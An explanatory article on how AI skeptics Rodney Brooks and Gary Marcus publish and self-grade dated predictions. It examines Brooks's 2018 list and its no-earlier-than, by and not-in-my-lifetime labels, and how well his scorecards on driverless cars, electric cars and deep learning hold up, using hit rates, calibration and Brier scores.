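# Annual self-scored prediction lists by AI skeptics

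## Who grades their own AI predictions, and how a prediction is scored

Some critics of AI hype publish lists of dated predictions and publicly grade themselves each year. Their grades do not always match other people's. In March 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted seven short predictions about the AI industry. At the turn of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat about one model announced in December. A reader whom Marcus had asked for a critique gave the same predictions 3.25 points out of 7.

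Forecasters who score themselves publish a list of dated predictions and return every year to mark which have come true. Marcus has drawn up such lists for 2024, 2025 and 2026. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one list going since he published it on 1 January 2018. It covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, with each prediction marked "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime". He promised to review it every New Year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. "The idea was to hold myself accountable for those predictions," Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), his eighth update. He adds comments and grades but doesn't change the wording of the 2018 predictions, so readers can check each grade against the original claim.

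Both men were responding to other people's expectations. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's explanation that his dates "were meant to slow down those expectations", which included the fear that truck-driving jobs were about to vanish and the hope of a human haven on Mars. Marcus contrasted his 2025 list with a guess by Elon Musk, who had said in April 2024 that AI smarter than any one human would probably exist around the end of 2025. A typical entry in either list therefore predicts that something will not happen yet. People who are far from skeptical about AI also grade themselves. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, in *12 Predictions for 2026*, scored his predictions for 2025 at 7.85 out of 10.

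### What Brooks and Marcus doubt

Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began graduate study in AI in January 1976 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984. According to his biography page, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he directed the university's AI laboratory and then its successor, CSAIL, from 1997 to 2007. He also co-founded iRobot and was its chief technology officer from 1990 to 2008. Brooks (2026) writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one of his companies has placed 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. His next company, Rethink Robotics, made factory robots to work alongside people and closed in October 2018, nine months after he published his list. He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories.

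His doubts are mostly about speed. Brooks argues that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across an economy all move at different rates, and that people go wrong when they infer one rate from another. His rule of thumb for robots, which Wladawsky-Berger reproduces, is that after the first laboratory demonstration of a task, a technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement before it works 99.9% of the time, and about ten more years for each further nine. By this rule, a robot that first folds shirts in a laboratory in 2026 would get down to one failure in a thousand attempts around 2036 at the earliest, and to one in ten thousand around 2046, which Brooks thinks is the minimum reliability for real work. This largely explains why so many of his dates are late. But the rule is one engineer's generalization about machines that act in the physical world, and it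 is much less clear that it should hold for software, which a company can ship to everyone on the day it works.

Brooks accepts that AI works. In January 2025 he wrote that new AI tools were in wide use in science and technology, but insisted that the world was "not on the verge" of replacing doctors, programmers or scientists. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, an essay from November, credits machine learning with "tremendous success after success". He compares it with steam power, which transformed the world for about two centuries but stopped being the best answer to new problems around 1900 (it never suited airplanes). He thinks present methods may reach a similar limit, and says he doesn't know when. This seems a sensible caution about betting everything on one technology, but nobody can ever mark it wrong because it has no date.

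Marcus is a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University. He too has been in business, as founder and chief executive of Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Gary Marcus*. He has criticized neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal connections, since before his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He now writes mainly in a newsletter that had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025 and takes paid subscriptions.

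Marcus mainly criticizes large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text to predict the next piece of text. They are the basis of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have improved LLMs in large part by scaling, which means making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power. Marcus doubts that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been invested on the premise that it will. He repeatedly points to weaknesses in LLMs' reasoning, factual accuracy and compositionality, the ability to work out what a whole means from its parts and their arrangement. He expects more from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks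 with older methods based on explicit rules and symbols.

In the post grading his 2024 predictions, Marcus wrote of these weaknesses that "AI will presumably solve all of these someday, of course," but he complained that current techniques had not done so. He also thinks AI can do harm despite its weaknesses. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his warning in October that the technology would cost lives and that self-regulation by companies would not prevent it.

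In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons for not reading too much into it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built for it. Marcus pointed out that medicine and business have nothing comparable. Brooks has long argued more generally that when people see a machine perform one task, they credit it with the wider competence that a human with that skill would have.

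The argument about Lean is a valid reason to doubt that the success will carry over to fields where answers can't be checked mechanically. Marcus's other argument, that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it, looks weaker. Human mathematicians also need collaborators, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. How much the need for a guide should count depends on how AGI is defined, and anyone grading a prediction about AGI faces the same question of definition.

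Marcus and Brooks are not independent forecasters, so when both predict that home robots will disappoint, their predictions are closer to one opinion than two. Crowe (2019), in *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots*, reported that they founded Robust.AI with three others to give robots common-sense reasoning, with Marcus as chief executive and Brooks as chief technology officer. AI researchers were then arguing over whether machines should learn nearly everything from scratch or start with some built-in concepts about the world, and Axios' *Teaching bots how the world works* (2019) placed the new company firmly on the side of built-in concepts. Marcus also refers readers to Brooks in his own prediction lists, on humanoid robots and on driverless cars.

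Brooks also has a commercial interest. In the 2026 post where he grades his robotaxi predictions, he contrasts Waymo's cars, which remote staff help out of trouble, with Robust.AI's robots, which he says have no remote operators and "just work". He may well be right about both, but he wrote the predictions, grades them, and is an executive at Robust.AI, so readers have some reason to want a second grader.

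### What makes a prediction gradable

A prediction can usually be scored if it names an event and a date. A neighbor's prediction that a new bakery will open by 1 June does both. If she says only that it will open "soon", she can't be proved wrong, because "soon" has no deadline.

It stops being enough when something odd happens. Say that on 30 May the owner lets in forty invited guests, or unlocks the door and sells bread from a bakery across town because the ovens haven't arrived. Someone then has to decide whether the bakery opened. That decision is the prediction's resolution, and the rules for making it are the resolution criteria. The neighbor could have settled the matter in April by adding that any member of the public must be able to buy a loaf baked on the premises. If she waits until June, she will choose between readings already knowing the result, and even an honest person tends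 to remember having meant the reading that makes them right. The decision is called self-grading if she makes it herself and an outside audit if somebody else does.

Forecasters who publish dated lists also make claims that fail this test. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) welcomed Brooks's sixth scorecard as a way to "put it all in perspective", and began with his remark that there "may be yet another AI winter" just around the corner. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The remark gives no date and doesn't specify how far funding must fall, and the word "may" makes it consistent with either outcome. It is rightly left out of the tables of dated predictions that Brooks grades.

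Tunguz's first prediction for 2026 is that businesses will "pay more for AI agents than people for the first time". The date is clear, but the event is ambiguous. It could mean that total spending on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) will exceed total spending on wages, or only that a company will pay more for an agent than for a person to do the same routine job. The explanation under the headline suggests the second reading, since Tunguz notes there that a ride in a driverless Waymo costs 31% more than an Uber on average. A grader who saw only the headline might well use the first.

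AGI is a harder case because the term itself is vague. When Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, he added that people would keep playing games to weaken the definition, or even define it in financial terms. That worry is fair, but the person making the prediction can just as easily make the definition stricter, and only fixing it in advance protects against both.

### From single grades to a score

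Once enough predictions have resolved, the simplest summary is the hit rate, the share of them judged correct. It is easy to overrate, partly because it covers only the questions the forecaster chose to ask. Brooks openly describes one he left out. Bitcoin traded at up to $14,377 on the last day of 2017, and he nearly included a prediction of when it would fall to $200. He dropped it because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. That was good judgment, but it also kept a probable miss off his record. He also made no prediction about launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he published his list and 582 times by January 2026. He says he "certainly did not foresee" that pace, but his hit rate doesn't reflect this.

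A hit rate also needs to be compared with a baseline, which is what a simple rule or a well-informed crowd would have predicted at the time. If bakeries in the neighborhood nearly always open late, predicting that one will open late earns little credit. The first item on Marcus's 2026 list, *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, is that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote there that he doubted many people would publicly disagree, so a hit would be little evidence of his skill. A "not yet" prediction deserves more credit when informed people were expecting the event, so scoring it requires finding out what they expected before the outcome was known.

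Neither measure takes account of how sure the forecaster was. A score can do that only if the forecaster states probabilities. Those probabilities can then be checked for calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

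The Brier score rewards a forecaster for being well calibrated and also for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose the neighbor makes three predictions:

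| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery opens by 1 June | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The bus strike ends this week | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| It snows in April | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Suppose she had left out the percentages and just said yes to the bakery, yes to the end of the strike and no to the snow. Treated as certainties, those answers have gaps of 0, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.33. She would have got two out of three right and still scored worse than by answering 50% to everything, because she was certain about the one she got wrong.

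Most entries in the two skeptics' lists are flat statements of this kind. Brooks gives a year but no probability. Marcus sorted his 2025 predictions into high, medium and low confidence, which is more informative, but he put no numbers on the labels. To compute a Brier score for him, someone must first assign a probability to each label. "High confidence" could mean 95%, which allows for one miss in twenty, or 80%, which allows for one in five.

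## January 2018: Brooks's list and its three kinds of date

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics could make wild claims about AI with "no responsibility for being right or wrong". He had spent months criticizing the hype and admitted that criticism was rather easy too. So on New Year's Day he published 43 predictions covering the next 32 years. He called himself a "techno-realist", not a pessimist.

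The predictions fill three tables. The first has 18 entries on self-driving cars, including electric and flying ones. The second has 14 on robotics, AI and machine learning. The third has 11 on human spaceflight and Hyperloop, a proposed system for sending passenger capsules through tubes at very high speed. The dates run from 2017, for academic complaints about the limits of deep learning, to 2048, for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

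Brooks also explained how he chose his dates. If nobody has demonstrated a technology in a laboratory, he assumes it is a very long way off. If only prototypes exist, he assumes it is still a long way off. If people already use versions of it at scale and only gradual improvements remain, it may arrive fairly soon, if there is demand for it. By this test electric cars were "easy", because manufacturers had been making wipers, brakes and seats for a century. Hyperloop was hard, because engineers would have to invent nearly everything, including a way to handle a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest station.

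He then allowed extra time for adoption. His example was IPv6, a new internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. In 2014, 99% of traffic still used the old one. Brooks wrote that his rules of thumb would have had IPv6 universal by about 2010. The example illustrates his point well, but it also shows his method failing badly by being too optimistic.

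### What "driverless" meant in the original post

Brooks defined a flying car carefully. Someone without a pilot's license, in office clothes and with perhaps a few hours of training, must be able to drive it anywhere a car can go and also travel 100 miles in it with much of the journey in the air. He gave no such definition of "driverless". He wrote of cars "without human drivers", and of the "actual unoccupied cars" that Waymo had begun running in Phoenix a few weeks earlier. In one entry he specified cars in "truly driverless mode", but he didn't explain what "truly" added. The phrase most naturally means that nobody sits at the wheel.

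The post doesn't mention people helping a car remotely, but a reader raised the subject in the comments by describing Starship's delivery robots, whose remote operators take over for road crossings and elevators. Brooks replied that he had been watching the company for a couple of years, and that its robots would still leave a problem for people who couldn't carry packages up their front steps. He didn't object to the operators. This is weak evidence about taxis, but it suggests that he didn't yet use remote help to decide whether a vehicle counted as driverless.

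A year later, Brooks (2019), in *predictions scorecard*, wrote that driverless means "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". In January 2026 he added that self-driving had implicitly meant "level 4" on the industry's scale of automation. A level 4 car never needs a human to take over, though it may work only in certain places and weather. Brooks may well have had this in mind in 2018, but a reader of the original post couldn't have known how he would treat a car that drives itself and sometimes asks a remote worker for advice. His later robotaxi grades depend on how he treats such cars.

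Brooks set another condition only in the text around the tables, where he wrote that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses". Taken strictly, this would rule out a driverless taxi service that loses money, even though the relevant entry specifies only the "first" such service in a major US city.

Shortly before the post, Brooks had tweeted that people last went to the Moon without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that the mission had tracked the spacecraft with Kalman filtering, a way of combining noisy measurements into a good estimate, and that this counted as machine learning. Brooks thought this was plainly wrong, and he expected people to stretch definitions in the same way to claim that the events he had predicted had already happened. He did not mention the opposite risk, that he might tighten a definition himself.

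At least one date in Brooks's later scorecards differs from his 2018 list, so anyone checking his grades has reason to check the original dates too. The 2018 post dates the first driverless taxi service to no earlier than 2022, as does Brooks (2021), *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. But Brooks (2022), *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, gives 2021. The January 2026 scorecard still gives 2021, though Brooks says there that he hasn't changed the text of the date column. The change looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect his grade, because he judged that no such service existed even at the end of 2021.

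### How the three labels work

NET means "no earlier than" the named year. BY means "by" the last day of the named year, since Brooks counts a BY 2018 prediction as correct if the event happened during 2018. NIML means "not in my lifetime", and for this purpose Brooks's lifetime ends in 2050.

| Label | What proves it wrong | When a grader can first mark it correct | If the event never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
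| NET 2027 | The event happens before 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Correct |
| BY 2031 | The event hasn't happened by 31 December 2031 | The day it happens | Wrong |
| NIML | The event happens before 1 January 2050 | 1 January 2050 | Correct |

Brooks gave BY 2018 for the next time a private company would launch people on a suborbital flight, which reaches space without going into orbit. Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December 2018, 18 days before the deadline, so a short delay would have made the prediction wrong.

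Brooks gave NET 2021 as the date for a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars. No such lane had opened by 1 January 2021, so the prediction was correct. A year later he changed its color in the table to show that he had been too optimistic, because nobody was working on the idea. In the 2022 scorecard he asked of this entry and one on self-parking garages, "Do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" Under the NET label he does, because it only claims that an event won't happen before the given year.

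Brooks labeled regular Hyperloop service between two cities NIML. A single working route before 2050 would prove him wrong, but strictly, nobody can mark the prediction correct until just after his 95th birthday. He has already marked it correct because the last Hyperloop company has gone out of business.

A reader involved with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked whether each date meant a 50% chance of the event happening by then. Brooks answered that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before their NET dates. If one did, a prediction made with that certainty would get the worst possible Brier score, 1. He told another reader that his only worry was having used too many BYs.

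Brooks's tables contain 53 dates, counting each one separately when an entry has more than one. Of these, 36 are NET ("no earlier than"), 10 are BY and 6 are NIML ("not in my lifetime"). If none of the events ever happened, the 42 NET and NIML dates would all be correct.

The remaining date has no label. Brooks wrote "Deployed systems: 2025" for a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognizable patterns. In January 2026 he judged that no such agent had arrived and that he had been "too optimistic". The prediction is a miss if he meant BY 2025, but a hit if he meant NET 2025.

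A late NET date is a bolder claim than an early one. Brooks gave NET 2032 for humans on Mars using cargo that had landed before them. One reader called this "completely unrealistic" and preferred NET 2050, with 2069 as the likely year. If people arrive in 2069, both NET dates will have been right, but an arrival between 2032 and 2049 would prove only the reader wrong.

NET dates alone also don't determine which of two events comes first. When another reader argued that doglike intelligence should arrive before dexterous robot hands, as it had in evolution, Brooks replied that he had given NET dates for both and so hadn't really specified an order. But he had also given the hands a BY date of 2040 (followed by "I hope!"), and doglike intelligence is NET 2048, so the hands come first if both predictions hold.

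### A window: the city that bans human drivers

Five entries combine NET and BY to make a window. One is that a major city will ban parking and human-driven cars from a "non-trivial portion" of its area "so that driverless cars have free reign". Brooks gave this NET 2027 and BY 2031, so he expected the first ban between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031. An ordinary pedestrian zone wouldn't count, because the ban has to be meant to make room for driverless cars. It is unclear how much of a city counts as "non-trivial".

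If a city had passed the first such ban in 2026, the NET date would be wrong and the BY date correct. If the first ban came in 2029, both would be correct. If it came in 2033, or never came, the NET date would be correct and the BY date wrong. Both dates can't be wrong, because a ban that came too early for the NET date would have met the BY deadline.

Brooks colors the two dates in a window separately, so every window adds at least one correct date to his hit rate, whatever happens. A stricter grader would count the window as one prediction, correct only if the event falls inside it. In July 2026 Brooks considered the NET 2027 date safe and the BY 2031 date "in grave danger", because no city except perhaps Singapore had given the idea any thought. If he is right about both, he will get one of the two dates correct, but the stricter grader would count the window as a miss.

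### What executives were forecasting in 2017

Brooks's dates looked late because car and technology companies were naming much earlier ones. Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017) reports Elon Musk's promise that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York that year. Toyota and Nissan were aiming for 2020, and BMW and Ford for 2021. In October 2017 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that fully autonomous cars would take "no more than four years", according to Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that collected such statements.

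There were reasons for doubt at the time. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* took the date seriously because companies with real production lines were now giving it, but pointed out that self-driving cars had repeatedly been predicted to be five years away. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had promised them within five years, and in 2014 Musk had made a similar prediction. Workplace Insight's *Driverless vehicles will be on our roads within three years* (2018) reported that the consultancy BDO had averaged the industry's forecasts, and that the carmakers' average was around 2 a.m. on 11 June 2021.

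Brooks made a chart of these forecasts from a snapshot of the Driverless Future page on 27 March 2017, and he has checked it against events ever since. He counted 12 of 21 forecasts as past their date in January 2021, 17 of 23 a year later, and 18 of 20 by January 2026. The total varies a little from post to post, but each time he found that none of the forecasts past their date had come true on time. In 2026 he added that none had come true late, either.

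That is a terrible record for the industry, though Brooks graded these forecasts too, and the companies weren't all promising the same thing. Nissan was talking about city intersections in heavy traffic. Toyota's goal for 2020 was a car that could enter and exit the highway and change lanes without the driver's help, and VentureBeat's *self driving car timeline for 11 top automakers* says Honda was also aiming for highway driving that year. Someone who graded each forecast by its own wording might give the modest ones better scores. The executives were also selling cars, chips and shares, so it was fairly easy to be more accurate than they were.

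The first dates on Brooks's list were only a little later than theirs. He thought a driverless taxi service with fixed pickup points could operate in one city from 2022, only months after Huang's deadline. He disagreed with them more about what would follow. He expected such services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025 and in fifty no earlier than 2028, and a taxi that could pick people up anywhere no earlier than 2032.

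### The electric-car forecast

Readers in 2018 disagreed about whether the list was pessimistic. One who had worked in computing since the late 1970s found the dates "reasonable, even a bit optimistic". Another thought Brooks was a little pessimistic, because phones had gone from the first analog models to the iPhone X in about 32 years. Brooks answered that new phones could spread without anyone giving up what they already had, but a city has a fixed amount of land and has to take space from somebody. *Worth Reading* (2021), a post on a computer networking blog, called the predictions "curmudgeonly and pessimistic" compared with the daily hype, but added that so far Brooks hadn't been too pessimistic.

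Brooks's prediction that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027 seems to have caused the most offense. He has since recalled that people on Twitter called him a pessimist for it, and that in 2021 someone cited it as proof that his driverless-car predictions couldn't be trusted. His own account is the main source for these criticisms. Under the original post, one reader bet that electric cars would make up half of new US sales by 2030. The two forecasts are compatible, since sales could pass 30% in 2028 and 50% in 2030. Brooks told another reader that he meant "truly electric cars", which excludes hybrids, while some other forecasters also counted plug-in hybrids.

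For a while his date seemed in doubt. Electric cars had 1.7% of the US market in 2020, and Brooks calculated in his 2022 scorecard that their share would have to double four times in seven years to reach 30%. He wrote that this might happen sooner than 2027, "But not by much", so he was far from 100% sure of the date. The share rose from 5.3% in the first quarter of 2022 to 8.1% at the end of 2023, then stayed between 7.3% and 8.9% until the middle of 2025. It jumped to 10.5% in the third quarter of that year as buyers hurried to use a federal tax credit before it ended on 30 September, but the share for all of 2025 was below 8.5%.

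In July 2026 Brooks marked the prediction correct six months early. Manufacturers had cut production, and the share of sales would have had to more than triple to reach 30%. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the prediction can't realistically fail, and anyone who expected 30% before 2027 was far too hopeful.

Brooks gets full credit for this prediction under the NET label, but his reasoning held up less well than his date. In 2018 he used electric cars as his example of a technology that could spread fairly quickly, but he now calls even 2027 "probably wildly optimistic". He points out that Norway reached 89% in 2024, largely because of how it taxes gasoline cars, and concludes that each country chooses whether to electrify. So the American result depended heavily on politics, which his test for easy and hard technologies leaves out.

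## 2019 to 2023: the first scorecards and the forecasts about deep learning

Brooks (2019) graded his list for the first time in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, which he called his "first annual self appraisal". His method has changed little since. Every New Year he copies the three tables from 2018 into a new post. The first three columns hold the prediction, its date and his 2018 comments on it. He adds dated comments only in the fourth column, so readers can see how his view of each prediction changes over the years. By 2023 that column had grown long and thin, so he cleared it in January 2024 and began again. His comments from the first five years are in the 2023 scorecard.

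Once Brooks thinks a date is settled, he colors it green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic, or deep blue if he was too optimistic. He uses a paler blue for NET dates that were right but now look optimistic, such as the one for the freeway lane. This makes his record look slightly worse than his own rules require. In January 2025 he added "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened early but not in the promised form.

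In January 2021 Brooks wrote that forecasters who had missed their dates could not blame Covid, because his predictions were "precisely about the unexpected having bigger impact" than other people allow for. Refusing such excuses is a good rule, because something unexpected delays almost every project, and forecasters could otherwise explain away almost any missed date.

In his yearly post, Brooks now reviews five broader forecasts as well as the 2018 tables. He made these forecasts, which run to January 2036, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

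### What the 14 correct predictions were

Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, reported 14 green predictions, four of them new, along with one red and one deep blue. The deep blue one was his forecast that a second American company would launch people into orbit by 2022, which Boeing had failed to do. He doesn't itemize the 14, but under his rules, counting every table row with at least one correct date, except the freeway lane, gives the same number.

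Nine of those 14 rows were green only because something had not happened before a given year. These included all four new ones, which turned green when 2022 ended without package delivery by driverless vehicles, self-parking garages, a "next big thing" in AI or a laboratory demonstration of a certain kind of conversational agent.

Only five rows predicted that something would happen, rather than that it would be delayed. Two were about launching people into space, and three were about people criticizing deep learning. So a good part of his early success at predicting events depends on how he graded those three.

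Brooks's earlier totals can't be used to follow the trend. In January 2022 he reported five green predictions, but if four of the 14 a year later were new, there must already have been ten. He had evidently reused an old sentence, since it still mentions "no new ones in January 2020".

### Academics, the press and investors

Deep learning trains neural networks that have many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and maps the total to a fixed range. Brooks says these networks had around 12 layers in 2012, the year computer vision researchers embraced the method, compared with two or three in earlier networks. By 2018 deep learning dominated AI, and Brooks expected doubts about it to spread from academics to the technical press, the popular press and investors.

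He dated the academic "rumblings" BY 2017, a deadline that passed the day before he published the list. Beside the entry he noted, "Oh, this is already happening". It counted as a correct prediction on his record, but he was describing something he had already observed, so he ran no risk of being wrong.

Brooks predicted that by 2018 the technical press would start reporting the limits of deep learning and of reinforcement learning in games, which trains a program by rewarding it for good play. In January 2019 he marked both predictions correct and linked to papers and news stories below the table. The second was easy to satisfy, since a few articles were enough. Still, the links let readers check the grade, and he doesn't always provide them.

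Brooks went much further in his forecast for the popular press, predicting that by 2020 it would start having stories "that the era of Deep Learning is over". In January 2020 he thought this hadn't quite happened. Opinion writers were increasingly saying it but reporters weren't, although he thought Axios and WIRED were getting close. A year later, with the deadline just past, he wrote that hype was still the main topic but that some outlets had accepted that deep learning was oversold. "So we are there," he concluded. His main example was an Economist article headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in".

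But describing deep learning's limitations is not the same as declaring its era over. Brooks had used the word "limits" for the academic and technical forecasts, so "over" should mean something stronger. In the same scorecard he complained that the New York Times had been too enthusiastic about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had received "breathless" coverage. Both systems use deep learning, which suggests that the press had not dismissed the method.

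This prediction looks like a miss, although Brooks colored it green. In January 2020 he had set his own test, that reporters must come out and say it, and the evidence he gave a year later doesn't meet that test. The prediction could be graded correct if opinion pieces count, because he predicted only that such stories would start, with no minimum number, and he had already seen some opinion pieces by January 2020. It could also be left ungraded, since he never specified which outlets count or how many stories it takes.

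He was more careful with a related forecast. He had predicted that it would be at least 2022 before the press and researchers outgrew Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. In January 2022 he thought this was about to happen, then asked in brackets whether he was "guilty of confirmation bias". Two years later he decided it had happened, because journalists had largely stopped mentioning the Turing test when they wrote about ChatGPT.

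Brooks had also predicted that venture capitalists would not realize before 2021 that a good investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning", meaning an existing business with deep learning added. In January 2021 he marked this date red, for too pessimistic. He said he had made the prediction out of frustration, which was "stupid of me" because many investors had already seen through the hype. It was his first red date, and still his only one in January 2023.

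He deserves credit for volunteering a miss nobody had pressed him on. But he gave no evidence for this grade either, and his 2018 comment had conceded that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly". In January 2025 he complained that hype "distorts where VC money goes". If investors never really learned the lesson, the original NET 2021 was correct and he should not have marked it as a miss. The prediction is probably best left ungraded.

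### Are large language models "beyond deep learning"?

Brooks predicted that the generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He didn't guess what it would be, but he said that somebody was already working on it and had published papers, and that none of the many claims to the title before 2023 would "pan out".

For several years Brooks was unimpressed by the technology he would later pick. In January 2021 he endorsed a comparison of GPT-3 to a Ouija board and wrote that its ramblings would keep it out of "any serious product". A reader objected that he was ignoring how such models improved as they grew, and that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being specifically trained to. A year later Brooks listed the ideas that were exciting people, including transformers, the network design behind LLMs, which can handle sequences such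 as sentences. He noticed that all of these ideas seemed to derive from deep learning. He wrote that if the field produced nothing else, he would "probably have to give" himself "a bad grade on this prediction".

In January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, he thought opinion was converging on neurosymbolic AI, but he doubted that the convergence would last. He wrote that LLMs "may find a niche". That remark was one of several undated forecasts outside his tables, so he never had to score it with a color.

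Brooks soon changed his mind. In January 2024 he wrote that by March 2023 it had been clear that LLMs were the next big thing, and he decided to "claim victory". The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani and colleagues, had appeared in 2017, so he had also been right that papers on the next big thing already existed. The Los Angeles Times accepted the claim, writing that the predicted event "happened in 2023". In January 2026 Brooks asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming and answered "No and yes". He said he was lucky on the date and had "no idea it would be LLMs".

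However, LLMs are deep learning models, and Brooks describes them as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers. The grade therefore depends on what "beyond" means.

Brooks's forecast could refer to the next thing to excite the field after the deep learning of the 2010s. In 2022 he said it was about what would replace deep learning "as the go to hot topic in AI", and noted that neural networks had already been the next big thing three times. If deep learning counted as new in 2012, though it revived an older idea with more layers, LLMs can count as new in 2023. This reading is reasonable and makes the prediction a hit.

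"Beyond deep learning" could also mean something other than deep learning. This is the more natural reading, and it is close to how Brooks himself was thinking in January 2022. On this reading, the next big thing he predicted hasn't arrived yet, but the prediction hasn't failed, because its BY date is the end of 2027.

| What "beyond deep learning" means | NET 2023 | BY 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The next craze after the deep learning of the 2010s | Correct, if LLMs became the agreed big thing only in 2023 | Correct |
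| A method that isn't deep learning | Correct | Open until 31 December 2027 |

The first reading makes part of Brooks's 2018 prediction wrong. Enthusiasts were already making large claims for transformer language models in 2020 and 2021, and if LLMs are the next big thing, those claims panned out, which he had said would not happen. The timing is also close. Brooks says that LLMs were in the public mind in December 2022 but were "not yet the big thing". The phrase "generally agreed" helps him, since agreement takes longer than a product launch, but someone who dated the emergence to ChatGPT's first weeks would mark the NET date wrong.

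On the stricter reading, the prediction looks likely to miss its BY date, and one of Brooks's newer forecasts supports this. He expects researchers to try replacements for today's artificial neurons over the coming decade, but he expects no clear winner by 2036. Something else, such as a neurosymbolic system, could still qualify, but it has little more than a year left.

Throwing the prediction out seems too harsh, even though Brooks defined neither "beyond" nor "big thing" and named nobody whose agreement would count. In January 2022 he wrote that a derivative of deep learning would probably earn him a bad grade, which gives graders some guidance. He did not yet know the outcome and had no reason to favor either answer. His comment was a passing remark, and he may not have imagined how large the derivative would be, but it is better evidence of what he meant than a reading he adopted after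 LLMs had succeeded. The fairest grade for now is a correct NET date and an open BY date.

Even if Brooks's prediction of a next big thing in AI is a hit, it deserves only modest credit. He explained his success by saying that "it always happens that way": AI has always had a next big thing, and somebody has always published the main idea years earlier. If so, a new one was likely to appear in a five-year window, and predicting one didn't require any view about which research would work. Brooks did badly on that question, since he had looked at the winning technology three years running and dismissed it.

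### A conversational agent with a memory

Brooks predicted that a conversational agent that could keep track of long-term context and avoid recognizable patterns would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 ("NET 2023") and deployed in 2025, a date he left unlabeled. He expected deployment to follow quickly because Google and Amazon had already put smart speakers in people's homes.

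In January 2023 he judged that nobody had done it. ChatGPT worked only in text and showed no understanding of its interactions with a person over time. A year later he said that "one half" had happened. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and he thought it didn't fall into recognizable patterns, though many readers who have learned to spot a chatbot's prose would disagree. But its only updatable memory was a buffer holding the current conversation. In January 2026 he called himself too optimistic, explaining that an LLM would need a record of past episodes and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

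Brooks may have scored himself too harshly. In 2024, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. This is a limited kind of long-term context, but millions of people could use it by the end of 2025, and the 2018 wording doesn't specify how much context is enough. By 2026 Brooks was asking for an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". This was a much harder test than his original one, and this time the change counted against him.

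He also suggested that the agent might have arrived on time if LLMs had not come along, presumably because researchers would have worked on other designs. Nobody can check that, and he had refused to accept the same kind of explanation from people who blamed Covid, but he still recorded the prediction as a miss.

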